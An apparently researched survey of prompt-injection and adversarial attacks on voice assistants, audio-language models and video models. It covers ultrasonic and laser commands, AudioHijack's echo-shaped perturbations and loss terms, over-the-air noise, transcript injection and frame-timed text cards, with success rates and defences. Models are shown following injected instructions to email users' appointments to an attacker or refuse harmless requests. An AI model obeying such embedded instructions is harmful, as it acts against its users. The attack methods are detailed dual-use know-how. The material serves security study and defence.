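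Some products asked for a spoken PIN before sensitive actions, though garage doors often needed none. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before the user had to use the phone app, but Google left PIN checks to the makers of connected devices. One of them, the smart lock maker August, set no limit on attempts. Sugawara and colleagues wrote a program that spoke one PIN after another to a Google Home, at about 13 seconds each, and it unlocked the door. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take 36 hours.

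Carlini and colleagues point out that a fixed spoken confirmation offers little protection because the attacker can play the confirmation too. They considered asking users to solve a random audio puzzle designed to be hard for computers, but Google's speech recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of the puzzles from one service and more than two-thirds from another. A beep or a flashing light requires less effort from the user, but people may ignore it, and it helps only if somebody is there. An attacker can also make the beep harder to hear by first telling the device to turn down its volume.

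Degrading the audio before recognition stopped some attacks. Carlini and colleagues randomly removed 8% of the samples in each recording, which reduced correct recognition of distorted commands from 42% to 27% and of ordinary speech by about one percentage point. Removing 20% reduced recognition of the commands to 7%, but recognition of ordinary speech fell by 14 points. Yuan and colleagues had more success by lowering the sampling rate to 70% of the original, which cut the success rate of their songs to zero for audio files and 8% for songs played over the air. They tested only existing songs, though, and an attacker could probably account for the lower rate when creating new ones, as Yuan and colleagues had done with noise.

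Detectors also worked well against the attacks they were built for. Carlini and colleagues trained one that caught 99.8% of the distorted commands made with black-box access but only 69% of the white-box ones, which were not in its training data. The DolphinAttack researchers' detector correctly classified all 14 test recordings, far too few to show how well it would work in a home.

DolphinAttack describes microphones that block ultrasound as the more basic solution and gives the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. But the newer iPhone 7 Plus accepted commands and could be woken from 12 cm, six times as far away as the 6 Plus, so Apple's newer hardware was not always safer. Opaque resin over the chip would block only part of a laser's effect, because the microphone's membrane also responds to light. It might work better for a device to compare its microphones and reject a command that only one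 of them picks up. Sugawara and colleagues aimed the laser at one microphone on devices that had several, and the devices obeyed even though the other microphones had picked up no command.

### What depends on the microphone and what on the software

Ultrasound and laser light create the false speech in the microphone, before any software processes it. If a newer assistant uses a microphone with the same flaw, its language model receives a recording or transcript of a command that nobody in the room spoke. Zhang and colleagues found large differences in range between Apple devices that all ran Siri, which suggests the hardware mattered most. Software also had some effect, since an ultrasonic command to the same iPhone SE worked from 30 cm with Siri but from only 16 cm with Google Chrome's voice search. A newer model that copes better with poor recordings might therefore respond from further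 away. These tests all used hardware from 2022 or earlier, so they don't establish how many current devices have the flaw.

The broadcasts and the self-commanding Echo worked without a microphone flaw because the devices acted on any voice that used the wake phrase. Replacing the recogniser with a language model doesn't change that, and it could make the consequences worse if the new assistant can read email or combine several tool calls.

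Distorted speech and altered songs depended much more on the old recognition software. The white-box sounds were designed for the statistical model in Sphinx or the neural network in Kaldi, and the songs already failed on DeepSpeech in 2018. The original recordings are therefore unlikely to control a current assistant. But the method for calculating such sounds is still useful to attackers, and researchers have since applied it to audio-language models.

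## Experiments on models that process speech directly

An audio-language model responds to the sound itself, so an attacker no longer has to get particular words into a transcript. Researchers have attacked these models with ordinary speech, noise played through a loudspeaker, and recordings altered in ways that sound like a slight echo. Audio jailbreaks are a different threat because the user is the attacker. For example, in *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) hid forbidden requests in spoken stories and report a 98% success rate on models including Gemini 2.0 Flash.

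### Spoken instructions that anyone can hear

The simplest attack adds a second voice to a recording. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested five models with four kinds of added sound:

- an everyday noise, such as a flushing toilet behind a conversation, to make the model misjudge where the conversation took place
- a spoken question that competed with the question the user had typed
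- a biased claim about men or women, added before the model judged whether the speaker would make a good engineer or leader
- a false benchmark, in which a voice told the model that the clip it was rating deserved top marks

The table shows the results without any defence. The first two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. The others give robustness scores, where 1 means the attack had no effect.

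| Model | Noise | Spoken question | Biased claim | False benchmark: emotion | False benchmark: sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 74% | 97% | 0.99 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 68% | 8% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 90% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| SALMONN | 36% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81% | 6% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

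No model did well on everything. GPT-4o-audio-preview almost completely ignored the biased claims but nearly always answered the spoken question instead of the typed one.

That 97% is far higher than the rate Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-Audio-Mini, which obeyed a spoken command to use a tool in only 1.3% of cases. The models differ, but the difference in the attacker's goals probably explains more of the gap. In Hou and colleagues' test, a voice read from the abstract of a scientific paper, the user typed a question about it, and an added voice asked another harmless question about the same abstract. Answering the wrong question departs much less from the user's request than calling an unrelated tool does.

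The noise test isn't really prompt injection, because a toilet flush contains no instruction. A person who heard the flush might also guess that the conversation took place in a bathroom.

The benchmark's robustness score measures how far the attack moved the model's ratings, so a model that gave every clip the same rating would get a perfect 1. SALMONN's 0.97 and 0.99 could therefore mean that it resisted the attack or that it rated clips poorly even without the attack. The robustness score for biased claims can't fall far below 0.5 even if the claim ruins every answer, so Qwen-omni-turbo's 0.43 is about as bad as that scale allows.

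Hou and colleagues found that models which follow instructions well tended to resist these attacks less, and that models with better scores on a safety test tended to resist them more. The comparison covers only five models, so one unusual result can change either trend. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its table in places. Hou and colleagues describe Phi-4-Multimodal as the most robust model in the emotion test, with a score 25 times that of Qwen-omni-turbo, but in the table it has the lowest score of the four models reported.

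The speed and volume of the added voice also affected the results. SALMONN resisted the spoken question three times as often when the voice played at 1.4 times normal speed as when it played at 0.6 times. In the sound-quality test, almost every model became less robust as the voice got louder. According to the abstract, attacks worked especially well at the start of a recording, but in the detailed results the pattern differs between attacks.

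A system prompt telling the model to follow only the user's original question helped some models. It reduced the spoken question's success rate from 90% to 68% on Qwen2-Audio and from 52% to 25% on SALMONN, but only from 97% to 95% on GPT-4o-audio-preview. All the added voices were synthetic and audible to a listener. These attacks would therefore suit recordings that nobody plans to play, such as a two-hour meeting that a user only wants summarised.

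### Noise played over the air

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio with noise that contains no recognisable speech. Using white-box access to the model, they calculated 2 or 4 seconds of noise that would make it write one of three sentences. One was a wake phrase, and the other two combined that phrase with an order to delete calendar events or send money. The calculation works on the same principle as for altered images, with sound samples in place of pixels.

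When the researchers supplied the noise as a file with no other prompt, the model wrote the chosen sentence every time. They then played noise from a Chromebook, recorded it with an iPhone 15, and gave the recording to the model. Noise calculated in the ordinary way never worked after being played and recorded.

To make the noise work despite distortion, the researchers distorted it at random while calculating it. They shifted it in time, added other noise, and erased random bands of frequencies.

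| Distortions used in the calculation | Success over the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and erased frequencies | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Erasing frequencies probably helped because small loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies badly, so noise that relies on a few narrow bands may lose them.

The 100% figure is based on only ten outputs, and the paper doesn't report how many separate recordings they came from, how far the phone was from the laptop, or whether the room was quiet. It also doesn't report whether people noticed the noise. The researchers limited the noise's strength in the file to a tenth of full scale, but its loudness in a room depends on the loudspeaker's volume setting.

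To succeed, an attack only had to make Qwen2-Audio write a sentence. The test involved no calendar or bank account, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out real wake-word detection and password checks for payments. The sentence could do harm only if a product treated the model's output as a command.

The wake phrase still worked every time when the system prompt included an instruction to ignore background noise. Simple audio processing did much better. Changing the sampling rate by 20% in either direction stopped the recorded noise completely, as did the strongest setting of a noise-reduction program. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, stopped it at every setting. The original file was harder to stop. It still worked after the 20% changes, and in 70% of cases after the strongest noise reduction.

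Many products already resample or compress sound, which might incidentally break an attack like this. But Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the processing could account for it when computing the noise. They had already found that time shifts defeated the noise unless the computation allowed for them.

The researchers also calculated noise that disrupts speech recognition. At the higher strength, Qwen2-Audio's transcripts had an average word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. Such noise could make a voice assistant unusable, but it doesn't make the assistant follow an attacker's instructions.

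### AudioHijack and the problem of audio tokens

Chen and colleagues developed AudioHijack, a method for altering an ordinary recording so that a model writes a response the attacker has chosen, whatever the user asks. The recordings that Bagdasaryan and colleagues made for PandaGPT in 2023 also produced responses chosen by the attacker. Such a response might be a false claim or a statement that the model will talk like a pirate, which it then does. It can also be a tool call, which the surrounding software will run if the format is correct.

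In models with discrete tokens, the codebook lookup rounds each acoustic feature to the nearest entry, which blocks the gradient the attacker needs. A common workaround is to pass the gradient straight through, as if the lookup did nothing, but that doesn't work here because the acoustic features and the language model's vectors have different lengths.

Chen and colleagues instead turn the choice of entry into a set of weights. If $e_t$ is the acoustic feature at time $t$ and $c_k$ is entry $k$ in the codebook, the weight of that entry is

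$$w_{t,k} = \frac{\exp\big((-\lVert e_t-c_k\rVert_2 + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((-\lVert e_t-c_j\rVert_2 + g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

Closer entries get larger weights. The random numbers $g_k$ make the choice behave like a draw from a probability distribution, a technique known as Gumbel-Softmax sampling. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread over the entries. The language model's input then becomes a weighted sum of its vectors $\Phi_k$ for the different sound tokens:

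$$\tilde e_t = \sum_k w_{t,k}\,\Phi_k .$$

Suppose a codebook has two entries, at distances of 1.00 and 1.10 from the feature, and a small change in the sound moves these distances to 1.01 and 1.09. The first entry is still the nearest, so the ordinary lookup gives the same result. But with a temperature of 1 and no random numbers, the weight of the first entry falls from 52.5% to 52.0%, which is enough to calculate a gradient.

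The real model never mixes tokens in this way, so an attack designed for mixtures might fail on it. Chen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a single token when they calculate the model's response and using the smooth weights only to calculate the gradient. The gradient is therefore approximate, but the attacker measures how the attack affects the model's true behaviour.

### Working with requests the attacker can't see

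Chen and colleagues trained a clip on 100 typed and spoken requests so that it would work whatever the user asked, much as Bailey and colleagues did with images. They tested it on 100 other requests.

They also noticed that failed attacks had something in common. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the result. In failed attacks, the user's request drew attention away from the altered audio. The researchers measured the audio's average share of the attention,

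$$W_d = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal Q}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K} W^{(l,h)}_{q,k},$$

where $\mathcal Q$ is the set of tokens in the attacker's chosen response and $\mathcal K$ the set of audio tokens. $L$ is the number of layers in the model, and $H$ is the number of attention heads in each layer, which calculate their weights separately. They then added a penalty of

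$$\mathcal L_{att} = \max(\kappa - W_d,\; 0),$$

which disappears once the audio's share reaches $\kappa$. They set $\kappa$ at only 1.5%. The average covers every layer and head, many of which may have little to do with the audio.

On Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral, clips trained on a single pair of requests produced the intended behaviour in 18 to 65% of tests with new requests. Clips trained on many requests always exceeded 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points for single-pair clips and 1 to 14 for clips trained on many requests, so most of the improvement came from varying the training requests. Clips trained on 20 requests still worked at least 64% of the time, so an attacker may not need many.

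### A change that resembles room echo

The previous section described songs in which the hidden command had about 70% as much power as the music. To make the change to the audio less noticeable, Chen and colleagues shaped it like reverberation, the many faint echoes a room adds to a sound.

Engineers describe a room's reverberation with its impulse response, which is what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. Combining this response with a dry recording makes the recording sound as if someone had played it in that room. Each sample of the result is a weighted sum of the current and earlier samples of the recording,

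$$s(t) = \sum_j \delta(j)\,x(t-j),$$

where $x$ is the recording and $\delta$ the impulse response. The attack starts with the response of a real room and adjusts its values. It cuts the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds, gives each piece its own version of $\delta$, and blends the joins. It then restores the original overall loudness. The full loss adds together the three aims:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{pen} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{att} .$$

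The first term is low when the model is likely to produce the attacker's response. The second is the distance between the altered clip and the same clip with the real room's echo. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 50, and ran the calculation for 2,000 or 3,000 steps.

For speech, the remaining difference between the altered audio and the echoing clip had about 0.1% of the clip's power. Two standard ways of adding a perturbation left differences of about 0.6% and 10%. The altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, compared with 2.23 and 1.18 for the other two methods.

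These figures support a narrower claim than the one in the press. Unlike the ultrasonic commands in the previous section, an AudioHijack clip is audible, and so is its echo, which the paper claims resembles natural reverberation. Futurism wrote that the sounds were "completely undetectable to the human ear", and the OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) also called the signals inaudible.

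The measurements also leave out the echo, because the researchers compared the altered clips with echoing versions of the originals. Somebody who knew the original might notice that the altered clip sounds as if it came from a different room. Listeners might also notice that the echo changes about five times a second, which doesn't happen in a room where nothing moves. The paper reports no listening test and states that no human subjects took part.

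### Success rates on open models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models. They tried to make a model:

- claim that it couldn't hear the audio
- refuse a harmless request
- state a falsehood
- pass on a malicious link
- adopt a different persona
- misuse a tool

The altered clips were 15 seconds long. Depending on the category, they produced the intended behaviour in 79 to 96% of tests on average.

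Excluding tool misuse, these experiments include 13,000 trials but only 130 recordings. The researchers prepared one clip for each of ten target responses on each model and tried each clip with 100 requests. The results are therefore good evidence that a clip keeps working when the user's request changes, but weaker evidence about how often an attacker would succeed with a new recording.

The attacks worked far less often on SpeechGPT, producing the intended behaviour in only 15 to 42% of tests, depending on the category. Every other model averaged above 90% in categories other than tool misuse. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's vocabulary of only 1,000 sound tokens, which gives the attacker fewer combinations to search. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which have far larger vocabularies, were as vulnerable as the rest. The explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT was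 the only model with such a small vocabulary, so something else about it could be responsible. Using a small vocabulary as a defence would also discard details of the sound that the assistant may need.

Three of the models could use tools. Clips made them run an unwanted web search in 91 to 100% of tests and download a file in 78 to 100%. The most harmful task required two tool calls, one to list the user's appointments and one to email them to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 95% of tests on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers had told it to ask.

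Attacks usually worked better when they aimed to make the model output the complete tool call rather than a sentence agreeing to make one. The researchers suspect this is because developers have trained these models too heavily to produce structured output.

The attack's success also depends on the length of the clip. On Voxtral-Mini, clips of 7.5 seconds still produced the intended behaviour at least 63% of the time, and clips of 10 seconds at least 75%. The researchers also tested whether an attack works within a longer recording by altering only 15 seconds of business calls lasting up to 10 minutes. They used Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and tried to make it claim that it couldn't hear anything.

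| Length of the recording | Success rate | Time to calculate the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 32 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 85% | 61 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 76% | 80 minutes |
| 7 minutes | 73% | 93 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 63% | 103 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 58% | 107 minutes |

The model probably gave less attention to the altered part because it had more sound to process. Altering 30 seconds of the 10-minute recording raised the rate to 89%, so an attacker who controls the whole file can partly make up for its length. Someone who speaks for only a few seconds in an hour-long meeting would have a harder time. The experiment stopped at 10 minutes because longer recordings needed more memory than the two graphics cards had.

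### Tests on Microsoft's and Mistral's agents

Chen and colleagues then tried their clips on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral. They made the clips for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini using the public versions of those models. They attacked the third, Voxtral Small, with clips made for Voxtral Mini, without having used Voxtral Small's weights. The two Voxtral models share an audio encoder but have different language models, with 24 billion parameters in Small and 3 billion in Mini. The table shows how often the intended behaviour occurred.

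| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it couldn't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The six rates average just under 75% for each of the first two agents and 45% for Voxtral Small. On Voxtral Small, the malicious link had the lowest rate, probably because one wrong character breaks a web address, whereas a refusal can be worded in many ways.

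For all these rates, the researchers chose 50 trials per category that had already succeeded on the local model, so the overall success rate of new clips would be somewhat lower.

The results for Voxtral Small are still notable because Schaeffer and colleagues found that images built to jailbreak one model didn't work to any useful degree on others, even those with the same encoder. Attacks through sound may transfer more easily, or the two Voxtral models may be unusually similar because the same company trained both. Testing the clips on a third company's model with the same encoder would help separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between different families of models remains insufficient.

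The researchers ran the tests through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), with tools they had defined. They did not use a finished app or an ordinary user's account, and they played no audio through a loudspeaker. The OECD's summary mentions smart speakers, but the paper leaves integrated platforms and real devices to future work.

Microsoft made a similar point in a statement that Futurism quotes. It said that the researchers had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers usually build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for extra protection. Microsoft described the experiment accurately but didn't say which of those protections would have stopped the attack. Chen and colleagues had reported the problem to both Microsoft and Mistral. Mistral didn't reply to the request for comment.

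Lead author Meng Chen said that closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack because little about their design is public, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026). The paper doesn't test these models, so it can't show how much harder they are to attack.

### Defences against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues first tried to defend Voxtral-Mini by adding a prompt that explained the attack, gave an example of a harmless exchange and a hijacked one, and told the model to ignore injected instructions. For four of the six categories, the attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points. The clips had been made to attack the model without this warning.

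They next had the model check whether its own response matched the user's request. This caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal responses. It caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse to help or claim that it couldn't hear, because those responses look like ordinary failures.

Two other methods checked whether the sound itself was unusual. One hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When it was set to miss attacks at the same rate as it raised false alarms, that rate was 21 to 36%. The other distorted the recording, for example by resampling it, and made a similar comparison, but did little better than guessing. The researchers think the distortions didn't remove the altered echo. If so, AudioHijack clips may withstand distortion better than Sadasivan and colleagues' noise, which failed after modest resampling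 once it had travelled through the air.

The most successful detector relied on the change in attention that makes the attack work. For each response, it compared the attention to the audio with the attention to the user's request in every layer and head. A simple classifier trained on these differences caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

In real traffic, the detector would raise far more false alarms per attack. If half of the test recordings were attacks, those figures imply that it flagged about 2% of harmless recordings. If only one recording in 10,000 were an attack, a service would get about 200 false alarms for every correct one. The company running it could still respond to an alarm by asking the user to confirm any sensitive tool call, which would disrupt users less than blocking the recording.

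An attacker who knows about the detector can also make the attack harder to detect. When Chen and colleagues lowered the attention target $\kappa$ from 1.5% to 1%, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The researchers tried only this change, and a more determined attacker might do better.

The detector also needs access to the model's internal calculations. A company that runs its own model can provide this, but a developer who uses somebody else's model through an API usually can't.

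### Evidence on current voice products

A limited search of news reports found no demonstration of prompt injection through sound against ChatGPT's voice mode, Gemini Live, Alexa+, Siri or a meeting note-taker, though some may exist. Chen and colleagues say an attack could happen in Gemini Live, ChatGPT's record mode and Zoom's AI Companion, but they tested none of them. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that Chen's team also injected audio into a live voice chat, but their paper describes no such test.

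The published experiments cover separate parts of a complete attack. Sadasivan and colleagues sent their noise through the air to a model with no tools connected, while Chen and colleagues got models to call tools but supplied the sound as files. An attack on a smart speaker that uses one of these models would have to trigger tool calls with sound sent through the air, and that sound would have to survive whatever processing the product applies.

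A participant in a meeting may be able to inject instructions into an automated note-taker simply by speaking them aloud. If the note-taker transcribes the meeting first and gives the language model only the transcript, an adversarial perturbation has to fool the transcriber, but a spoken instruction reaches the model as ordinary text, which models usually follow more readily than speech. The other participants would hear the instruction, but anyone who missed the meeting and relied on the summary would not.

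The closest case in a product involved a voice assistant, but the instructions arrived as text. The security company SafeBreach found that attackers could manipulate Google's Gemini through message notifications on a phone, including those from WhatsApp and Slack (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*). One version exploited the way Gemini reads notifications aloud. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026), Gemini skips the content of links, so an attacker could put the real question inside one. The user would hear only a harmless prompt and say yes, which Gemini could take as permission for a sensitive action, such as controlling smart-home devices or changing a contact's phone number.

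This weakens the case for requiring the user's confirmation, at least in voice products. A screen can show the full request, but someone only listening depends on the assistant to read out everything they are agreeing to. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google mitigated it in mid-November by improving the classifiers that check content.

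## Experiments with video

A video can carry an instruction as text or altered pixels in its frames, as speech in its soundtrack, or as words in its transcript or captions. An assistant may receive all of these or only one. If it receives only the transcript or captions, the attack reaches it as text, without pictures or sound.

### Instructions in a YouTube transcript

In May 2023, Johann Rehberger edited the transcript of one of his own YouTube videos, adding instructions at the end to print a message that the injection had succeeded and then tell jokes as a genie. ChatGPT followed the instructions when he asked it to summarise the video, as he shows in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, on his blog Embrace the Red. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, ChatGPT needed a plugin, VoxScript, to summarise YouTube videos,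 and the plugin read their transcripts and descriptions.

The attack therefore reached GPT-4 as ordinary text and doesn't show how the model would have treated the same words on screen or in speech. Someone watching the whole video without captions would not have seen or heard the instructions. Willison (2023) called the attack the first prompt injection against a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild, although Rehberger attacked only his own session.

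Rehberger also tried the attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. It failed only because Bard couldn't load the transcript, so it described other videos or made things up.

An attacker who can rely on the transcript doesn't have to worry about which frames the model receives or whether it can read them, but does have to get past any text filter.

### The gaps between frames

Suppose a model takes frames at intervals of $g$ seconds, and an attacker inserts a card of text that stays on screen for $d$ seconds. If the attacker places the card at random, the chance that at least one sampled frame contains it is about

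$$P = \min(1,\; d/g).$$

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes 16 frames from a two-minute video, or about one every 8 seconds. A card shown for one second then has about a 1 in 8 chance of reaching the model, and a card shown for four seconds has about a 1 in 2 chance. A card shown for 8 seconds or more always appears in at least one frame.

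| Frames the model takes | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a one-second card |
|---|---|---|
| 16 from a two-minute video | 8 seconds | 1 in 8 |
| 32 from a one-hour video | about 2 minutes | about 1 in 116 |
| 1 per second | 1 second | certain |

Open models sample either a fixed number of frames or frames at a fixed rate. ShareGPT4Video takes 16 frames however long the video is, so it skips more of a longer one. VideoLLaMA 3 takes one frame per second, as Gemini does by default.

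An attacker can compensate for the gaps between sampled frames by leaving the text on screen throughout the video or by repeating it. With ten one-second cards at independent random positions, the chance that at least one appears in the 16 frames would be 74% ($1 - (7/8)^{10}$). Either method also gives a viewer more chances to notice the text.

If a product samples frames predictably, an attacker who knows exactly which ones it takes could put text in those frames alone. In a video with 30 frames per second, each would last a thirtieth of a second, and a viewer might notice only a flicker. This would resemble an image-scaling attack, because the words would be prominent only in what the model receives. None of the experiments below tested this, and a small change in timing when a website processes the upload could make the attack fail.

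Sampling also affects filters. A filter that checked 16 frames from a two-minute video would miss a one-second card seven times out of eight, even if the assistant sampled a frame every second and so always received the card.

### Footage that models fail to mention

Cao and colleagues tested whether five open models would report obviously harmful footage in otherwise ordinary videos. They inserted clips showing violence, crime or pornography into 200 videos and asked each model whether the video contained that type of content. They counted every "no" as an omission. The table shows the average omission rates.

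| How the researchers inserted the footage | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of four seconds of the video | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| In a corner of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Half-transparent, over every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Gaps between frames can't explain all of the misses, because the half-transparent footage was in every frame and the models still missed most of it. The researchers also tested one model's image encoder separately, and it recognised the harmful footage much more often than the complete model did. This suggests that the language model made little use of what the encoder detected.

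The clip's size also affected the omission rate. The corner clips covered 4% of the frame. In a separate test of one model, the omission rate fell below 20% for all three types of content only when the clip covered about a quarter of the frame.

A model could correctly answer "yes" without understanding what happened. In one example, the harmful clip ran from 1:15 to 1:19 of a 2:39 video, but the model placed it at around 103 minutes.

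These results give some reason to doubt that a brief text card would control such models. But the test measured whether models reported a scene when asked, not whether they followed an instruction. A full screen of large text may also be easier for them to use than a few seconds of violence.

### Samplers that choose frames by the question

Some newer systems use samplers that score each candidate frame for relevance to the user's question and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) repeated the four-second test with three of these samplers. Replacing part of the video had fooled models that sampled at fixed intervals about 90% of the time. With the new samplers, the average rates were 42%, 30% and 17%. The test favoured the samplers because the researchers gave them a description of the harmful clip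 to look for.

The researchers then altered the clip's pixels to make its frames seem irrelevant. They looked for a single change $\delta$, of at most 8 levels out of 255, that gave the lowest value of

$$L(\delta) = \frac{1}{hl}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{k=1}^{l} r(f_j+\delta,\; q_k).$$

Here $r$ is the relevance score, $f_1, \dots, f_h$ are the clip's frames, and $q_1, \dots, q_l$ are five differently worded queries about the harmful event. When given the altered clips, the models missed the harmful content in 84 to 97% of cases on average, depending on the sampler and model. Re-encoding the video at a lower resolution cut the attack's success rate by 48 percentage points.

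This attack also makes the sampler skip frames, whereas someone who plants an instruction wants the sampler to choose the frame containing it. If small pixel changes can lower a frame's score, they can probably raise it too. An attacker might not need them, because a frame with text that repeats a likely question, such as a request for a summary, could score well on its wording alone. The study tested neither idea.

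The researchers left out commercial models because, according to published descriptions, those models still sampled frames at fixed intervals. That may no longer be true of Gemini, since Google has announced a mode that loads frames as needed to answer the question.

### A patch that survives averaging

Many video models also average or compress the features of their frames to save tokens, which weakens pixel changes designed for still images. In a simplified case, a change adds $d_t$ to the features of frame $t$, and the model averages over $F$ frames. What remains is

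$$\bar d = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{t=1}^{F} d_t.$$

Averaging 16 frames reduces a change in one frame to a sixteenth of its strength, and unrelated changes to different frames partly cancel. If every frame gets the same change, that change keeps its full strength in the average.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, put the same patch in the same place in every frame. They had white-box access to three open models and computed patches to make them ramble instead of answering briefly. On driving videos, the average answer from LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B grew from 28 tokens to 334, and the average delay from 1.1 to 9.4 seconds. An attack developed for still images produced only 31 tokens. Each patch also worked on videos that weren't used to compute it.

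People would probably notice the patch, although the researchers suggest they wouldn't. It replaces part of the picture outright, and the calculation only required its colours to be valid.

This experiment measures overload and, like the omission studies, doesn't test whether a model obeys an instruction. Overload could still be dangerous if a driver were waiting for an answer. The calculation did push the models towards a repetitive text that the researchers had chosen, much as Bailey and colleagues pushed LLaVA towards a fixed sentence. The same method might produce a prompt injection if the target were a tool call, but the researchers didn't try this.

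### Instructions in frames

*Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did measure how often models obeyed injected instructions. It used a benchmark by Lu and colleagues that inserts a three-second clip of white text on black into a video. The text was an instruction to output a random string, while the user asked an ordinary question about the video. The table shows how often two open models produced the string without any defence, for the benchmark's videos, its images, which had a block of text added to one side, and its recordings, which contained a spoken instruction.

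| Model | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 4.6% | 8.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 8.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |

These figures show that small models sometimes follow instructions on a text card that is on screen for only a few seconds, although anyone watching would see it. They don't establish that video is the most dangerous of the three input types, because each type came with different questions, and the text filled the screen in the videos but sat beside the picture in the images.

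The card also made answers less accurate when it didn't take control of the model. The smaller model's accuracy on the user's questions about videos fell from 38% to 20%.

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) also puts written requests into videos, but it tests jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

### False answers on screen and in the soundtrack

Research on newer commercial models has mostly used false statements instead of instructions. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) overlaid videos with a voice that repeatedly stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They also gave the wrong answer as on-screen text and as text in the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose that answer.

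| Model | No attack | Speech | On-screen text | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18% | 61% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 48% | 50% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10% | 43% | 57% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 32% | 41% | 47% |

On-screen text misled two of the Gemini models more often than text in the prompt did. This is consistent with the finding that models usually follow instructions in the text prompt more readily, because believing a false statement is different from obeying a command.

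The attacker also had the large advantage of knowing the question and the possible answers. In another test, where the voice only named an object that wasn't in the video, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the false answer to 7% of questions about the sound and fewer than 1% of questions about the pictures.

Combining speech and on-screen text sometimes made the attack much stronger. When both named the same wrong object, Qwen gave that answer to 83% of questions about the pictures, compared with 24% for speech alone and 50% for text alone. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the combination strengthened the attack only on questions about the sound.

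Chen and Ghadiyaram also asked 16 people whether they noticed the added voice. At a very low volume, people missed it in 77% of ratings, but Qwen gave the chosen wrong answer only 22% of the time, up from 18%. At the volume used in the main tests, Qwen gave that answer 55% of the time, and people noticed the voice every time.

Two of their tests came closer to prompt injection. In one, a voice told Qwen that a video was safe and that Qwen would return the label "Harmless". The share of harmful videos that Qwen labelled harmful fell from 26% without the attack to 8% with it. In the other, Qwen had to use two camera images and a spoken request to choose a robot's task, though no robot carried out the tasks. A competing spoken request made Qwen choose the attacker's task in 25% of trials, and adding the same request as text in one image raised this to 70%.

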